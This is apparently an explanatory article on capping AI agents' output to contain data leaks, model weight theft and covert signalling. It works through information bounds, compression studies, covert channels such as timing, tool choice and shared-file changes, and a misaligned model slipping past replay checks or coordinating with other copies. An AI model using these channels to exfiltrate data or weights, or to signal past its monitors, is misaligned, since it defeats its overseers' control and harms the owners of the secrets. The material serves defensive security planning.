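# Limiting the Output of AI Agents to Contain Leaks and Covert Signals

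## What output limits are and what they are meant to stop

An output limit is an enforced rule on how much an AI system may send out, or in what form. It is meant to protect information that the system holds or can read, such as customer records, passwords and the model itself. Because the limit restricts how much information can leave, it still works when an attacker has disguised stolen data well enough to escape notice.

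Output limits rely on a model's weights being far larger than the text it sends to a user. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds, and they make up most of a large language model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts the average text user's output at ten pages of 500 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. At that rate, one user's answers would take about 140,000 years to add up to the size of Kimi K3.

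A thief who has broken into the machine that holds a model's weights still has to copy them out, and a low enough limit on outgoing data makes that slow. Both the proposal in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* and the bandwidth controls that the AI developer Anthropic has put in place rely on this delay. Such limits give much less protection to small secrets such as a password, which fits in a single short answer.

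### Basic terms

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 70,000-word book is about 100,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then draws one.

An inference server is a computer that holds a model's weights and runs the model to answer requests, such as a question a customer types into a chat window. A tool call is a model's request to other software, for example to look up a calendar entry or send an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) describes AI agents as models that plan, call tools, read untrusted data and act on the results. A tool call that reaches an outside system is output, just as a reply is, because the words of a web search go to whoever runs the search engine. Egress means all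 data leaving a protected system, whether in a reply or a tool call. Exfiltration means moving data out without permission.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A yes or no answer carries at most one bit, a choice among 16 options at most four, and one token from Kimi K3's vocabulary at most a little over 17. Entropy is the average unpredictability of a source, measured in bits. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains it as the expected surprise over all outcomes, where an outcome with probability P has a surprise of −log₂ P.

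$$H(X) = -\sum_i P(x_i)\,\log_2 P(x_i)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If an agent approves 99 of every 100 expense claims, each decision has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the reader can nearly always guess it.

That low figure describes honest behaviour, so a defender should not use it as a limit on dishonest behaviour. An agent that wants to signal can approve and reject equally often, so that each decision carries a full bit. Channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, accounts for this because it is calculated for the most informative mix of messages the sender could choose.

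### Caps and formats

An output cap is an enforced limit on how much an agent or server may send out in a given time. A format restriction requires outputs to take one of a defined set of forms, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or a typed field. *MNC* (2026), a paper on private communication between agents, considers a scheduling task in which agents know why their users are unavailable, but the coordinator needs only one feasible meeting time.

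Suppose such an agent reads Dana's calendar, and its operator caps each reply at 200 bytes (1,600 bits). The sentence "Dana has chemotherapy on Tuesdays" takes 33 bytes, so the cap would not stop it.

If the operator requires the agent to return one of 16 half-hour slots, the agent can no longer write the sentence, and each reply carries at most four bits. The agent could still leak information by following a code in which each slot stands for a different illness. The format restriction also doesn't limit the total number of bits. A coordinator that asks 400 times in a day can collect 1,600 bits, as many as one free-text reply carried, so the operator also needs to cap the number of replies.

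Many AI services already let the caller limit the length of a response. Moonshot AI's sample code for Kimi K3, for example, sets a maximum of 4,096 tokens. Such a limit keeps answers short, but the caller chooses the number and can raise it or send the request again. A limit protects a secret only if someone other than the suspect party sets it, and only if it applies to the total output across requests.

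### The confinement problem

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before language models existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service program owned by someone else. The service needs the data to do its job, so the customer cannot refuse access. The customer wants assurance that the service will not pass the data to the program's owner, and Lampson called providing that assurance the confinement problem. Wrong answers from the service give the customer evidence for a complaint, but Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign that anything has happened.

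Lampson listed the escape routes that came to mind and sorted them into three groups:

- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, since the owner must get a copy and the service can encode customer data in it. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Getting to zero takes much more drastic measures.
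- **Storage channels** are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Some are easy to miss. If a system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the service can signal one bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed. Lampson showed that three such files are enough for a continuous stream: one holds the bit, another marks it as ready, and the last marks it as received.
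- **Covert channels**, in Lampson's sense, are not meant to carry information at all. A service that varies its mix of computing and disk use changes the speed of the machine, and another program can measure the change. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

For an AI agent, the reply to the user corresponds to the bill. A shared folder or a ticketing system is a storage channel, and the timing of replies is a covert channel. Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly. Moskowitz and Kang count storage channels as a type of covert channel, and the term now usually means any path that carries information but was not designed for communication.

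Lampson's surest remedy was total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this quite impractical. A milder rule, masking, lets the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system then has to enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead when the customer can accept some leakage. Output limits likewise accept some leakage but bound how much can pass through an agent's ordinary replies and tool calls.

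According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 response to Lampson that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert channels seems to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lipner was writing about programs with well-defined outputs, but an agent's main legitimate channel is free text, which is much harder to close without making the agent useless.

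*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's setting from specified programs to learnt agents that act strategically. Inspection is less useful for these agents. An auditor can in principle look for a leak in a conventional service by reading its code, but reading a model's weights gives no comparable view of what the model will do. Output limits are therefore more attractive, because they require no knowledge of the agent's intentions.

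### Two adversaries

The party behind a leak may be an outside attacker or the model itself, and the two have different powers.

A compromised server is an inference server whose software an attacker controls. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) analyse an attacker who can read the weights, because the server needs them to run, and can rewrite any outgoing message. An outside partner may choose the questions and the sampling settings, including the random seed that fixes which tokens the software draws. Brown and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who collects the data through fake customer accounts. Their defender inspects all traffic for unexpected formats, so the attacker has to use steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking content.

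Rinberg and colleagues assume that even this attacker cannot tamper with the logs or the separate machine that checks them, send out a message that answers no request, or use side channels such as timing. These assumptions are demanding because a defender has to build and maintain the systems that make them true.

A misaligned model pursues aims its operators did not intend, while the software around it works correctly. It acts only through its outputs and tool calls. It can pass on what it learnt in training and what it reads during its work, which may include customer files or login credentials. It ordinarily has no access to its weights as a file. It does not fully control its wording, because it supplies probabilities and the server's software draws the tokens. It cannot forge logs or rewrite another user's reply, but it can influence the length of an answer and the choice and order of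 tool calls, all of which can carry information.

Some defences work against a compromised server but not against a misaligned model. In a replay check, for example, the defender reruns a logged request on a trusted machine to see whether the output is the same. This can expose a compromised server because the altered reply differs from what the model would have written. A misaligned model passes the check because the trusted copy is the same model and writes the same reply. Rinberg and colleagues accept a version of this gap in their scheme, which offers no defence when a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

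An output cap enforced outside the server applies to both a misaligned model and a compromised server, because it limits how many bits leave regardless of who chose them. A misaligned model with tools that reach the server's own software may also be able to take over the server, and the defender should then assume the model can do anything a compromised server can.

### Two harms

To leak a secret to someone who does not have it, the adversary has to send as many bits as the secret holds, except any that the receiver already knows or can guess.

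Coordination is a different harm, in which agents act together in ways their operators would not allow. It may take very little information. Covert signalling means passing a message through text or behaviour that appears to serve another purpose. If one agent prepares payments and another approves them, the first needs to signal only one bit to tell the second to let a particular payment through. Two copies of the same model may not need to communicate at all, because they may independently reach the same decision when they see the same facts, and no limit on communication prevents that.

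Capacity, the standard measure of a channel, is also unreliable for short messages. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes one clock tick, the second two, the third four, doubling each time. Its long-run capacity is zero, but a sender can still transmit four bits in 15 ticks without error. A four-digit PIN needs 14 bits, which take 16,383 ticks, or about 16 seconds if a tick lasts a millisecond. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" that accounts for the length of the message and how accurately it arrives.

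The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and systems that only a continuous leak at a high enough rate can compromise. An agent holding a password is in the first group, and a server holding terabytes of weights is in the second. In either case, the defender has to set a leak budget, the largest number of secret bits it will accept losing in a stated period.

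### Time to leak

For a secret of known size, the basic calculation is a single division:

time to leak = size of the secret ÷ usable rate

The usable rate is the part of the egress rate that the adversary can fill with secret data. At a usable rate of 1 megabit per second, leaking one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

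| Secret | 1 Mbit/s | 1 kbit/s | 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 TB | 93 days | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| Customer file, 10 MB | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.26 seconds | 4.3 minutes |

Brown and colleagues apply the same division to a public AI service. They divide the compressed size of the weights by the product of the bits sent to each user per day, the number of accounts the attacker controls, and the fraction of the output that can hold hidden data. Their model also includes a fixed chance *p* that the defender notices on any given day, so the attacker has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*T* of finishing a theft that takes *T* days. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 93-day theft succeeds about 39% of the time. If the output rate is cut to a tenth, the theft takes 930 days and the chance of success drops to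 about 1 in 11,000.

A defender can also slow the theft without cutting total traffic, by reducing the fraction of it that a thief can use. Rinberg and colleagues report that their checks cut this fraction to below 0.5% for one model. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through a server's normal traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They add that a model that takes months or years to steal may no longer be worth having.

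Keys can also lose their value if the owner replaces them. If a 256-bit key changes every day, an output limit would have to keep the information an attacker can extract well below 256 bits (32 characters of plain text) a day, because an attacker who has most of a key can guess the rest.

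## Working out how many bits a secret takes

To set an output limit, a defender first lists the information that must not leave and estimates how many bits each item takes. The estimate can start from a file's stored size, but a thief needs only enough bits to rebuild something useful, which can be far fewer.

The table below gives stored sizes for six kinds of secret. The last column shows how long one person would have to use a text service to produce the same volume, at the 240,000 bits a day that Brown and colleagues assume for an average user.

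| Secret | Stored size | Bits | Time for one user's text to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 12.5 trillion | 140,000 years |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 10 to 200 MB | 80 million to 1.6 billion | 11 months to 18 years |
| Database of 100,000 customers, 100 bytes each | 10 MB | 80 million | 11 months |
| One page describing a training insight | 3 kB | 24,000 | 2.4 hours |
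| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 256 | 1.5 minutes |
| A single yes or no | 1 bit | 1 | under a second |

Closed models may be larger than Kimi K3. A comment on the post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that frontier models are 1 to 10 terabytes, based partly on Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion weights for Grok 4.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises an existing model for one task or customer. The post gives the size range in the table. In its example, an organisation runs a public model with a private adapter, so the adapter is the only part worth stealing. At 1 GB of egress a day, a 100 MB adapter could leave in 2.4 hours.

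### Allowing for what the receiver knows

The harmful part of a file may be much smaller than the file. Suppose the database in the table belongs to a health insurer, and a thief wants to know only which customers have a particular illness. If the receiver already has the customer list, the thief can send a yes or no for each customer, in list order, which takes 100,000 bits instead of 80 million.

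If 1% of customers have the illness, each answer has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, as each expense claim did in the earlier example. Ideal compression would therefore fit all 100,000 answers into about 8,100 bits, or 1 kilobyte. Revealing whether one named customer has the illness takes a single bit.

A limit that protects the whole database for months could therefore let the most sensitive column out in an hour. The defender needs separate entries for the full file, any columns that would do harm if leaked alone, and a single record. The same applies to documents. The page in the table takes 24,000 bits as plain text, but perhaps a tenth of that when compressed with a language model.

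### How far model weights shrink

The size of a model is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each. Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight and then reduce this to 8 or 4 to make the model cheaper to run. The size Willison reported for Kimi K3 works out to about 4.5 bits per weight.

A model compressed for ordinary use must still answer requests quickly. A thief doesn't need this, so they can send out a much smaller, partly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues measured how small the copy could be before repair stopped working. They tested two Alibaba models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Their main measure was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

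| Model | Repair training | Bits per weight | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | none (original) | 16 | 56.5% |
| | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | none (original) | 16 | 70.5% |
| | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 50 million tokens | 1.52 | 48.5% |

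Brown and colleagues' main result is the 1.15-bit copy of the smaller model, which lost 1.6 percentage points. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the model's original training. When they gave the same repair training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6%, no better than guessing. A thief therefore could not have got the model's knowledge from the repair training alone.

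The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per weight. It also received only a twentieth of the repair training, so the worse result could be due to its size, the reduced training, or both. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits per weight, a standard compression method designed for running models did about as well as the one designed for theft.

Brown and colleagues suggest that large models may be easier to compress. They compressed Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight and found that the compressed weights remained close to the originals. This would shrink the model 160-fold, from 140 GB to less than 1 GB. However, they measured only the average error in the weights and did not run full evaluations of the recovered model. A small average error does not guarantee a working model, because some weights matter much more than others.

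Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, gives some support for the trend, since its larger models had lower error at a given level of compression. But we can't derive a figure for a current frontier model from these results. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised blocks, called experts, for each token, and Brown and colleagues tested no models with this design. An exam score also gives little indication of whether a repaired model could still complete a day-long programming task.

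How much a model can be compressed also depends on its starting format. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work with weights in a 4-bit format, so its published size of 1.56 terabytes already reflects much of the saving from 16 bits. At 1.15 bits per weight, the model would take about 400 GB, roughly a quarter of that size. Dividing the published size by 16 gives 98 GB, which overstates the compression the experiment supports by a factor of four.

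Defenders can avoid this mistake by working in bits per weight instead of compression ratios. One bit per weight is a reasonable planning figure, since the result for Qwen2-1.5B comes close to it. A cautious defender would also check whether the output limit is still low enough at a tenth of a bit per weight, which for Kimi K3 would mean a copy of 35 GB.

### From size to the chance of success

Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days a theft takes as follows:

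$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

*M* is the model's size and *E* is each user's daily output, both in bits. *N* is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day, *s* is the fraction of the output that can hold hidden data, and *c* is the compression ratio.

The compression ratio *c* is a fraction, so 16-fold compression gives *c* = 1/16. A smaller *c* means a faster theft. Entering 16 by mistake would make the estimated theft time 256 times too long.

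For a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. Their upper estimates for the attacker are 200,000 accounts and a hidden fraction of one tenth. With text output alone and no compression, the formula gives 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size (*c* = 1/32) cuts the time to 188 days. This is an extreme level of compression, but they say the recovered model still performs to some degree. If each user also receives one image a day, the transfer takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

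Brown and colleagues set the daily chance of detection, *p*, at 0.1%. A thief who needs *T* days therefore has a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of finishing undetected. For text alone, compression raises that chance from about 0.25% to 83%.

A theft can still succeed even with a higher detection rate. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the weights 16-fold cuts the theft to 6.25 days and raises the chance of success to 94%.

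The defender can also use this calculation to set the output limit. To hold the thief's chance of success to 1% at the same daily detection rate, the defender has to make the theft last about 458 days. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the limit has to be low enough that sending the uncompressed weights would take 20 years.

These results depend on a fixed daily chance of detection, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active attacker might be easier to catch. If the daily risk rose in proportion to the volume taken each day, an attacker who doubled the rate would halve the time but double the daily risk, and would gain almost nothing. Compression would still help, because it reduces the total volume the attacker has to take.

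The model also ignores the computing work needed to compress the weights on the compromised server. This overstates the danger, because the defender might notice that work. The model treats a theft as failed if the defender detects it before the last piece has left, which understates the danger if part of the weights is useful.

### Making the weights harder to steal

A defender could try to increase *M* × *c*, the number of bits a thief has to take. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model further to make its weights less compressible, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder. Even if the thief had to take 10% more bits as a result, the 6.25-day theft would take less than seven days.

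In 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed a more ambitious defence, which is to transform the weights regularly. This is possible because different sets of weights can produce identical outputs. If a model multiplies a number by 6 and then by 4, the server can replace those weights with 3 and 8, and the model still multiplies the number by 24. A thief who copies the first weight before the change and the second one after it gets 6 and 8, which multiply to 48 instead of 24.

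Brown and colleagues applied this principle to a model's attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. The server would apply a new transformation at regular intervals, so pieces stolen in different intervals would not fit together. They hoped that a thief limited to a small piece per interval would end up with mismatched pieces that cost as much to repair as training a new model.

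Brown and colleagues conclude that the transformations are insufficient on their own. They showed that a thief can undo much of the transformation by converting the stolen pieces to a common form. In a test on a single layer, tens of training steps then made the weights useful again. Recovering every layer at once proved much harder, so they did not demonstrate that a whole model can be recovered with little computation. Adding noise to the weights increased the thief's reconstruction error by nearly 50% and reduced MMLU accuracy by 6%, but they expect a sophisticated attacker to filter out such noise. A defender who uses the transformations should not assume any extra time when calculating *T*.

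Forensic watermarks can also help trace a stolen model. The owner makes tiny changes to each copy's weights to record where and when it was running. If a stolen copy turns up, the owner can read the mark to learn which server it was stolen from. In Brown and colleagues' test, the mark held 128 bits and took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer. They could still read it without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

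They consider watermarking the most promising of the defences they tested because it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. However, they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The repair training in their compression experiment used 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the watermark test, and came after compression had discarded most of the stored bits. The owner also needs access to the stolen weights to check for a watermark, and will not have it if the thief keeps them private.

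### Short secrets

A key or a single record is small enough to leak quickly without compression, even through some channels with zero capacity. Besides the channel that slows down with each bit, Moskowitz and Kang describe one that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick of the clock and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but it could leak 100 bits of a 128-bit key. A computer could easily try the roughly 270 million combinations for the other 28.

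Under Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, the defender specifies the length of message that matters, the time within which it would do harm, and how accurately it has to arrive, then decides which combinations are tolerable. They suggested tightening the criterion for more sensitive information.

The time in the criterion affects how an operator should write an output cap. Suppose an operator allows 30,000 bits a month, thinking of this as 1,000 bits a day. Unless there is also a daily limit, an agent can send a 24,000-bit page in its first reply.

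How accurately a secret must be leaked to be useful depends on the kind of secret. A sentence about someone's medical treatment is still readable if one letter in ten is wrong. A 256-bit key with 26 wrong bits is still secure if the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, because there are more than 10³⁵ sets of positions to try. If those 26 bits are missing instead and the receiver knows where the gaps are, there are only 67 million possibilities to try.

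Noise does little to stop an agent from leaking a yes-or-no answer. If each transmission arrives correctly 90% of the time, the agent can send the answer three times, and a receiver who takes the majority will be right 97% of the time. The agent can do this under a cap that allows many short replies.

### Training insights

Some short secrets are extremely valuable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They note that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

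These insights range in size from a few sentences to training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which someone could have given away in a casual conversation. They say such insights lack the natural "size defense" that protects weights.

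Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. An insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and skilled staff to use it. Its value also lasts only until other researchers discover the same thing, which may take weeks or years. That period is the time to use in the small message criterion.

An insight can take very few bits to convey if the receiver already knows enough. If a rival has a list of 16 promising training methods, telling it which one succeeded takes four bits. If it is considering only one method, telling it whether that method works takes one bit. Insights can also include knowledge of what does not work, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in their analysis.

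Much of this information can leave without passing through an AI system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in security and AI, who repeatedly named human sources as the greatest concern, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference. This is expert judgement, not a count of actual leaks, but a limit on a server's output does not cover these routes. Outsiders may also be able to infer some techniques from a product's normal behaviour.

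Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which gives each person and system access only to the insights they need. They warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted material to employees who aren't authorised to see it. An assistant that writes 500-word answers can fit the whole page from the table into one answer, so the operator has to keep the page away from the assistant or restrict the form of its answers.

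## Counting what permitted outputs can carry

Once a defender knows how many bits a secret takes, they need to work out how many bits the agent's permitted outputs can carry. They can find an upper limit by counting the possible outputs. If an observer can tell N different outputs apart, one output reveals at most log₂ N bits, however the agent encodes the secret.

In the earlier scheduling example, the agent can send at most 16 different messages by choosing a slot, whatever code it uses. Encryption and compression may change which message each slot stands for, but they don't change the number of slots.

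A series of outputs can be counted the same way. Two choices among 16 slots have 256 possible outcomes, which is eight bits, and *k* choices among N options have N^*k* possible outcomes, which is *k* log₂ N bits. This remains true if the receiver picks each question after seeing the last answer, because each answer still has only N possible values. If the choices have different numbers of options, the number of outcomes is the product of those numbers, and the total in bits is the sum of the bits for each choice.

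For free text, the defender can count tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. A 500-word answer is about 714 tokens, so it carries at most 11,900 bits. Letting the agent stop early adds less than a thousandth of a bit to this limit, because nearly all possible token sequences are full length.

### Why the bound holds

In Shannon's theory of communication, the information that an output *Y* gives about a secret *X* is their mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*). This is how much the observer's uncertainty about the secret falls, on average, after seeing the output. It also equals the fall in uncertainty about the output for someone who learns the secret:

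$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 N$$

The term *H*(*Y*|*X*) measures how unpredictable the output remains to someone who knows the secret. It can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most the entropy of the output. An output with N possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve, so it is also at most log₂ N.

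*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a similar proof for computer programs. A program reaches the ceiling only if the secret fully determines the output and every output is equally likely.

Mutual information is an average, which suits a channel that people use many times. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes that it is less suitable when an attacker sees only one output or a few. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), showed how far the average can mislead by comparing two programs. Suppose that each one holds a random 64-bit secret:

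- The first program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. Its mutual information is only about 8.2 bits, but an observer learns the entire secret one time in eight.
- The second program always prints the last nine bits of the secret. Its mutual information is nine bits, so it looks slightly worse than the first, but the observer has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the rest.

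Smith proposed measuring a leak by how much it improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Boreale (2014), in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, writes this measure, called min-entropy leakage, as the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{leakage} = \log_2 \frac{\text{chance of a correct guess after seeing the output}}{\text{chance of a correct guess before}}$$

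By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9. Counting outputs gives the same figures, because the first program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs and the second has 2⁹.

The log₂ N bound also holds for min-entropy leakage. Let *V*(*X*) be the probability of the likeliest secret, which is the observer's chance of guessing correctly before seeing anything. After an output *y*, the observer guesses whichever secret is now likeliest, so the overall chance of success is:

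$$V(X\mid Y)=\sum_{y}\max_{x} P(y\mid x)\,P(x)\;\le\; N\,V(X)$$

Each term in the sum is at most *V*(*X*), because the probability *P*(*y*|*x*) can't exceed 1. There are N terms, so the output can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most N. The proof also holds for an agent that picks its outputs partly at random.

For example, a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. One choice among 16 slots can raise this to at most 16 in 10,000, and three choices to at most 4,096 in 10,000. Four choices could reveal the whole PIN.

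A thief may also get several tries, or gain something from a partly right guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* covers such cases with a "gain function", which assigns a value to each guess. The "miracle" theorem shows that the leakage never exceeds the maximum min-entropy leakage, whichever gain function applies. The defender can therefore use log₂ N without knowing exactly what the thief wants to do with the secret.

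### How loose the bound can be

The bound describes a sender who uses every output as efficiently as possible, and honest software usually leaks much less. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The program answers yes or no, so its capacity is one bit. But the answer is almost certain to be no, so it reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average.

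The gap can widen as answers accumulate. Smith compares password checking with binary search, in which each question asks whether the secret is above or below some number. In both cases, each answer can carry at most one bit. But 64 password guesses can produce only 65 different histories, which is about six bits, while 64 well-chosen binary-search questions can produce 2⁶⁴, enough to identify the secret exactly.

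A defender might try to replace log₂ N with a lower figure by studying how the system normally behaves. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example in which ten parallel copies of a channel leak 0.13 bits, while adding up their capacities gives a bound of 4.1 bits. A method that ignores very unlikely secrets lowers the bound to 0.74 bits.

These lower counts assume that the defender knows how secrets determine outputs, which is a reasonable assumption for a fixed program but not for a misaligned model. As with the expense claims earlier, the defender should count each yes-or-no answer as a full bit.

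### What makes two outputs different

N has to count outputs as separate whenever the receiver can tell them apart, even if a human reader would not notice the difference. Two replies can look the same on a screen but differ in their spacing or in characters that do not display. If the software passes those differences on, the replies count as separate outputs.

Refusals and timeouts also count as outputs. An agent that can choose one of 16 slots, refuse, or let the request time out has 18 possible outputs and can send up to 4.2 bits instead of four. The defender can exclude an output from the count only if some mechanism prevents the agent from producing it. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, because a misaligned model can ignore it.

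The count also depends on which adversary the defender has in mind. A model that acts through its tokens can send at most 11,900 bits in a 714-token answer. A compromised server can send any bytes the connection accepts, so an answer of the same size, about 3,000 bytes, can carry up to about 24,000 bits.

Different observers see different outputs. A customer reads the reply, a search company sees the search terms, and someone watching the network may see only the size and timing of encrypted messages. The defender should count everything that any of these observers can see, unless it has good reason to think they are not working together.

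### Channels besides the words

An agent makes many choices apart from what it writes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system that gives agents a short list of permitted operations, such as fetching a document or sending a message, instead of general access to files and networks. They conclude that even this design cannot completely eliminate covert channels, and they identify four that remain:

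- **Timing:** the agent varies the interval between its calls.
- **Size:** it chooses a longer or shorter version of a legitimate output.
- **Presence:** it either calls an operation or doesn't.
- **Content selection:** it picks among several acceptable summaries, phrasings or orderings.

Zhao and colleagues suggest padding, batching and rate limits to reduce these channels until they are hard to exploit. They describe an architecture but do not measure how many bits the channels could still carry, so an operator would have to measure that itself.

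Their list is a good start, but error messages and changes to shared files deserve separate entries. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) gives error messages that deny access to a file as an example of an information source that ordinary access controls overlook. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) adds the number and order of messages to these sources. Metere, who works for a company that develops such monitors, also points out that an agent can always leak one bit by deciding whether to send anything.

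Suppose a company's support agent may send customers only one of 16 stock replies. The table shows what else the agent might control while it handles a ticket.

| Channel | What the agent can vary | Options | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | which stock reply it sends | 16 | 4.0 |
| Length | an attached log of 1 to 500 lines | 500 | 9.0 |
| Order | the sequence of five routine checks | 120 | 6.9 |
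| Choice of tool | which of eight search tools it uses | 8 | 3.0 |
| Refusals and errors | success, refusal or error | 3 | 1.6 |
| File changes | which of 20 shared files it updates | 1,048,576 | 20.0 |
| Whether it acts | whether it sends a follow-up message | 2 | 1.0 |
| Time | the minute of the hour when it closes the ticket | 60 | 5.9 |

An agent using only the stock replies would need 64 tickets to send a 256-bit key. With all the channels together, it can send about 51 bits per ticket, so five tickets could be enough. The file changes contribute the most because the agent can choose whether to update each of the 20 files, which adds one bit per file.

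Adding the rows can overstate the total because some combinations may be impossible. For instance, an agent that returns an error may not be able to attach a log. The sum is still an upper limit for these channels, and comparing the rows shows the operator where a restriction would help most. Fixing the set of files the agent updates would remove 20 bits per ticket, while cutting the stock replies from 16 to eight would remove one. The table leaves out the log's contents, which the operator would have to count separately if the agent can influence them.

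### Measuring a timing channel

The simplest timing channel is a single message that the agent can send in any of several time slots. If the receiver can distinguish 60 slots, the choice adds log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits to whatever the message contains. If the agent can time the message to the millisecond and the receiver can measure it as precisely, an hour contains 3.6 million slots and the choice adds 21.8 bits, which is more than one token from a 100,000-token vocabulary can carry.

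An agent that sends many messages can signal through the pauses between them. Suppose each pause lasts either one second or two. Each pause then carries one bit, but the rate in bits per second is harder to calculate, because a covert message that uses more of the short pauses takes less time to send.

Shannon's approach is to count how many different messages fit into a given time. Let *N*(*T*) be the number of sequences of pauses that last exactly *T* seconds. Every sequence begins with a one-second pause or a two-second pause, so:

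$$N(T) = N(T-1) + N(T-2)$$

The recurrence *N*(*T*) = *N*(*T* − 1) + *N*(*T* − 2) gives one sequence for one second, two for two seconds, three for three seconds, and 89 for ten seconds. Over long periods, the number of sequences grows by a constant factor *x* each second. Substituting *N*(*T*) = *x*^*T* gives *x*⁻¹ + *x*⁻² = 1, so *x* is about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.69 bits per second, or roughly 41 bits a minute.

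For any set of signals with durations *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the general equation is:

$$\sum_i x^{-t_i} = 1, \qquad C = \log_2 x$$

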